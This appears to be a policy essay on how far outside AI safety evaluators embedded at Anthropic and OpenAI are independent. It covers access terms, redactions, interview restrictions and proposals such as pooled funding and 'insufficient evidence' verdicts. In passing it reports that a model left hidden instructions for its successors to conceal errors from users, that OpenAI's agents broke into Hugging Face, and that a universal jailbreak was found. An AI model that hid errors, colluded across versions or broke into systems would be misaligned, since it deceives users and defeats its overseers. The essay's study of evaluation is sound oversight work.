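Anthropic announced its terms for METR's access on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic excluded the architecture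 because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it said it would generally try to share such details if the stakes were high enough.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms protect METR's freedom to publish an unfavourable conclusion more than its freedom to publish the supporting evidence.

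Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but get less access than METR. If SecureBio didn't report a problem, readers couldn't tell whether it had found none or Anthropic had refused permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

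Anthropic also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR comes close to meeting these conditions, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that several developers have given it free access and usage. Accenture meets them less well because Anthropic pays it directly.

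The six METR staff are not allowed to share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This keeps Anthropic's secrets safer, but it also means fewer people can catch the team's mistakes.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

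### OpenAI's agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower.

Apollo Research will look for signs that OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during its training, to leave instructions for later versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will get code, training data, records of models' reasoning and access to partly trained models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

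*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI would presumably like Apollo to confirm each claim. Clear claims are easier to refute than vague ones, but Apollo also learns from these what result to expect. The software testers in earlier studies seldom looked beyond their specification.

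OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If five people in a department of 50 know about a problem, ten randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them 69% of the time. A company that picks the ten itself could easily leave out all five, even in good faith, by choosing people who share its view of what matters.

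Apollo will publish two reports and can list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten reassuring things and ten worrying ones, and OpenAI confirms nine of the reassuring ones and three of the worrying ones. Three quarters of what readers see will be reassuring, although the interviews were evenly balanced. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm some statements and explain how this limits its conclusions. That should make readers more cautious, but they still won't see the missing evidence.

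METR has more control over its methods. OpenAI chose the first training run METR will examine, which is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward). But METR will set its own priorities within that run, and it will be able to test partly trained models and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is less than METR had proposed. Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

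Goodfire will use its own software to study the inner workings of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might sell itself to a developer still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

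The agreements at least give evaluators more time. Apollo will have four months, while the three outside researchers who investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had six days on site. Those researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

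### The dismissals and the promise of employee-like access

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

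OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for judging key safety claims.

Neither these replies, which defend the programme, nor the former employees' criticism of it explains the dismissals. The timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI fired the employees for supporting outside evaluation.

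The agreements don't match Altman's promise. Employees can normally talk to colleagues without permission and read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could use OpenAI's Slack, where staff message one another, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI may be starting small or backing away from the promise, and the terms of later agreements will be better evidence of which it is doing.

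### Which kinds of independence the terms secure

In the table, a dash means that published descriptions of the rule or agreement mention no such provision.

| Rule or agreement | Interest | Expectation | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law, optional for developers) | Evaluator must show independence | – | Methods must be documented, not different | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Auditor must be an independent third party | – | – | – |
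| EU Code of Practice (some situations only) | Assessor must be independent | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Assessor must be independent and licensed | – | – | – |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Assessor must be independent | – | – | – |
| Anthropic and METR | No payment or shares | No, METR sees internal estimates | Largely, but with Anthropic's data | – |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | – | No, SecureBio reviews Anthropic's report | Limited by the narrow task | – |
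| OpenAI and Apollo | – | No, the claims reveal the hoped-for answers | Partly, own tests of agreed claims | – |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Doubtful, OpenAI's staff are the main audience | – | Yes, own software | – |
| OpenAI and METR | No payment | No, METR sees OpenAI's monitoring records | Yes, within one training run | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | – | No, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests | Partly | – |

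The laws mainly address evaluators' conflicts of interest, while the contracts do more to govern their methods. No law or contract keeps the expected result from evaluators, although a contract could easily require them to record their own estimates before seeing it.

A contract could require evaluators to try their methods on models with planted flaws, including some that the developer's own tests had missed. An evaluator that missed the same flaws would be a poor choice for checking that developer's work. Even with this requirement, no contract can guarantee that an evaluator's errors will be independent of the developer's.

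### Standards for evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to ask the model any question and ideally to examine its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. SecureBio's review of Anthropic's report seems to fall short on presentation, because it can't be published without Anthropic's approval. Apollo can choose its methods but has to stay within an agreed scope.

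AEF-1 is used to judge a single evaluation by an evaluator who already has access, while Adan and colleagues focus more on who can get access and keep it. They count resources as fully the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw them at will during the funded period, so a charity's grant counts fully but free credits from a developer count only partly. By this measure, METR still depends partly on developers.

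In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, based largely on how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

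A higher level isn't always more independent. An auditor who reads more internal documents is harder to deceive but also learns more about what the company expects. Brundage and colleagues address conflicts of interest separately. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so evaluators have helped write the standards that others may use to judge them.

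### Whether evaluators depend too much on the companies

The harshest critics think better terms would not be enough. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that developers dominate their evaluators because they decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. It cites unnamed insiders who said they would lose access if they publicly criticised the companies. It also quotes an earlier interview in which METR's chief executive said that nothing METR had done so far amounted to meaningful oversight, partly because of confidentiality agreements.

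Under Anthropic's October 2026 terms, METR can now publish criticism without permission. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it wrote that it did not think an Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. This one case, involving a company that had publicly invited scrutiny, shows that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access, but evaluators working with other companies may have good reason to be more careful.

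The essay's other complaint is that staff move between evaluators and AI companies. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, two founders of Apollo left for Goodfire, and senior people at UK AISI came from OpenAI and DeepMind. People who share a culture may worry about the same failures and test for the same things. They may also be reluctant to criticise friends or a future employer.

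A commenter on the essay replied that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to bad decisions rather than to people's connections. This is a fair defence of individuals, but shared training can cause shared errors without anyone making a decision that looks bad, and outsiders may never notice that evaluators failed to think of a test. Cooling-off periods would reduce the career incentive but not the shared habits of thought, and they would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Pairing people from the industry with people from other fields would probably help more.

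The essay also accuses evaluators of shifting the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until someone shows that a model is dangerous. Commenters replied that the public has to make the case for new laws anyway, and that lawmakers can require evaluations more easily if competent evaluators already exist. Illinois has since required evaluations, though not necessarily because evaluators already existed. An audit requirement also doesn't settle what happens when an auditor can't reach a conclusion.

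### Proposals for reform

Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would stop evaluators from depending on one developer's fees. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, and that industry and civil society advise the nonprofit that runs the fund. Because the forum's members are AI developers, the companies under evaluation would help set up the body that chooses their evaluators. The fund would also list approved evaluation methods. This would keep out incompetent work, but if every evaluator used the same few methods, any flaw in those methods would affect all their results. A fund could avoid this by approving evaluators on their record and setting aside money for new methods.

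A fund can't give evaluators access, and if contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after an unfavorable report. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. These sanctions would probably require a law.

When a third party assigns the evaluator, as in the Gujarat trial, evaluators can't attract clients by being lenient. Suppose five evaluators wrongly clear 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of dangerous models. A developer that can choose will tend to pick the last, which will pass half of its dangerous models. With random assignment, the average is 30%. But if only one of the five knows enough about biology to test for weapons risks, random assignment will often pick one that doesn't. It would be better to choose at random among those qualified for the particular question, even if there are only two.

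Rechecking a sample of reports works less well when there are few evaluations. If a supervisor rechecks one report in five at random and always detects a false report when rechecking it, an evaluator that falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of getting caught. With two false reports, the chance is 36%. A supervisor of AI evaluators should therefore recheck part of every report. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could do this, an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

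Such a body could also help with redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. If the body read the full report, it could state publicly whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would have a second opinion based on the same evidence.

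An evaluator should also be able to report "insufficient evidence". Suppose an evaluator has enough time and access for a sound test in 60% of cases. A sound test clears 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, while an inadequate test finds no danger in either. If the evaluator must answer "safe" or "dangerous", and answers "safe" whenever it finds no danger, it will clear 97% of safe models and 46% of dangerous ones. A clean report then raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to only 68%. If the evaluator instead reports "insufficient evidence" after every inadequate test, it will clear 57% of safe models and 6% of dangerous ones, and a clean report will raise the probability to 90%.

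This verdict would have been useful in April 2026, when UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. It took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI couldn't properly verify the final version. The fix may have worked, but an outside evaluator could honestly say only that it didn't know, and OpenAI was free to release the model anyway.

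The effect of an "insufficient evidence" verdict depends on whether it delays the model's release. If it doesn't, the developer has a reason to withhold whatever might lead to a worse verdict. If it does, the developer has a reason to provide access quickly and bears more of the burden of proof, as the critics want. Evaluators could also misuse the verdict by calling the evidence insufficient whenever they dislike a reassuring result, so they should state before testing what access, time and results they would need to reach a conclusion.
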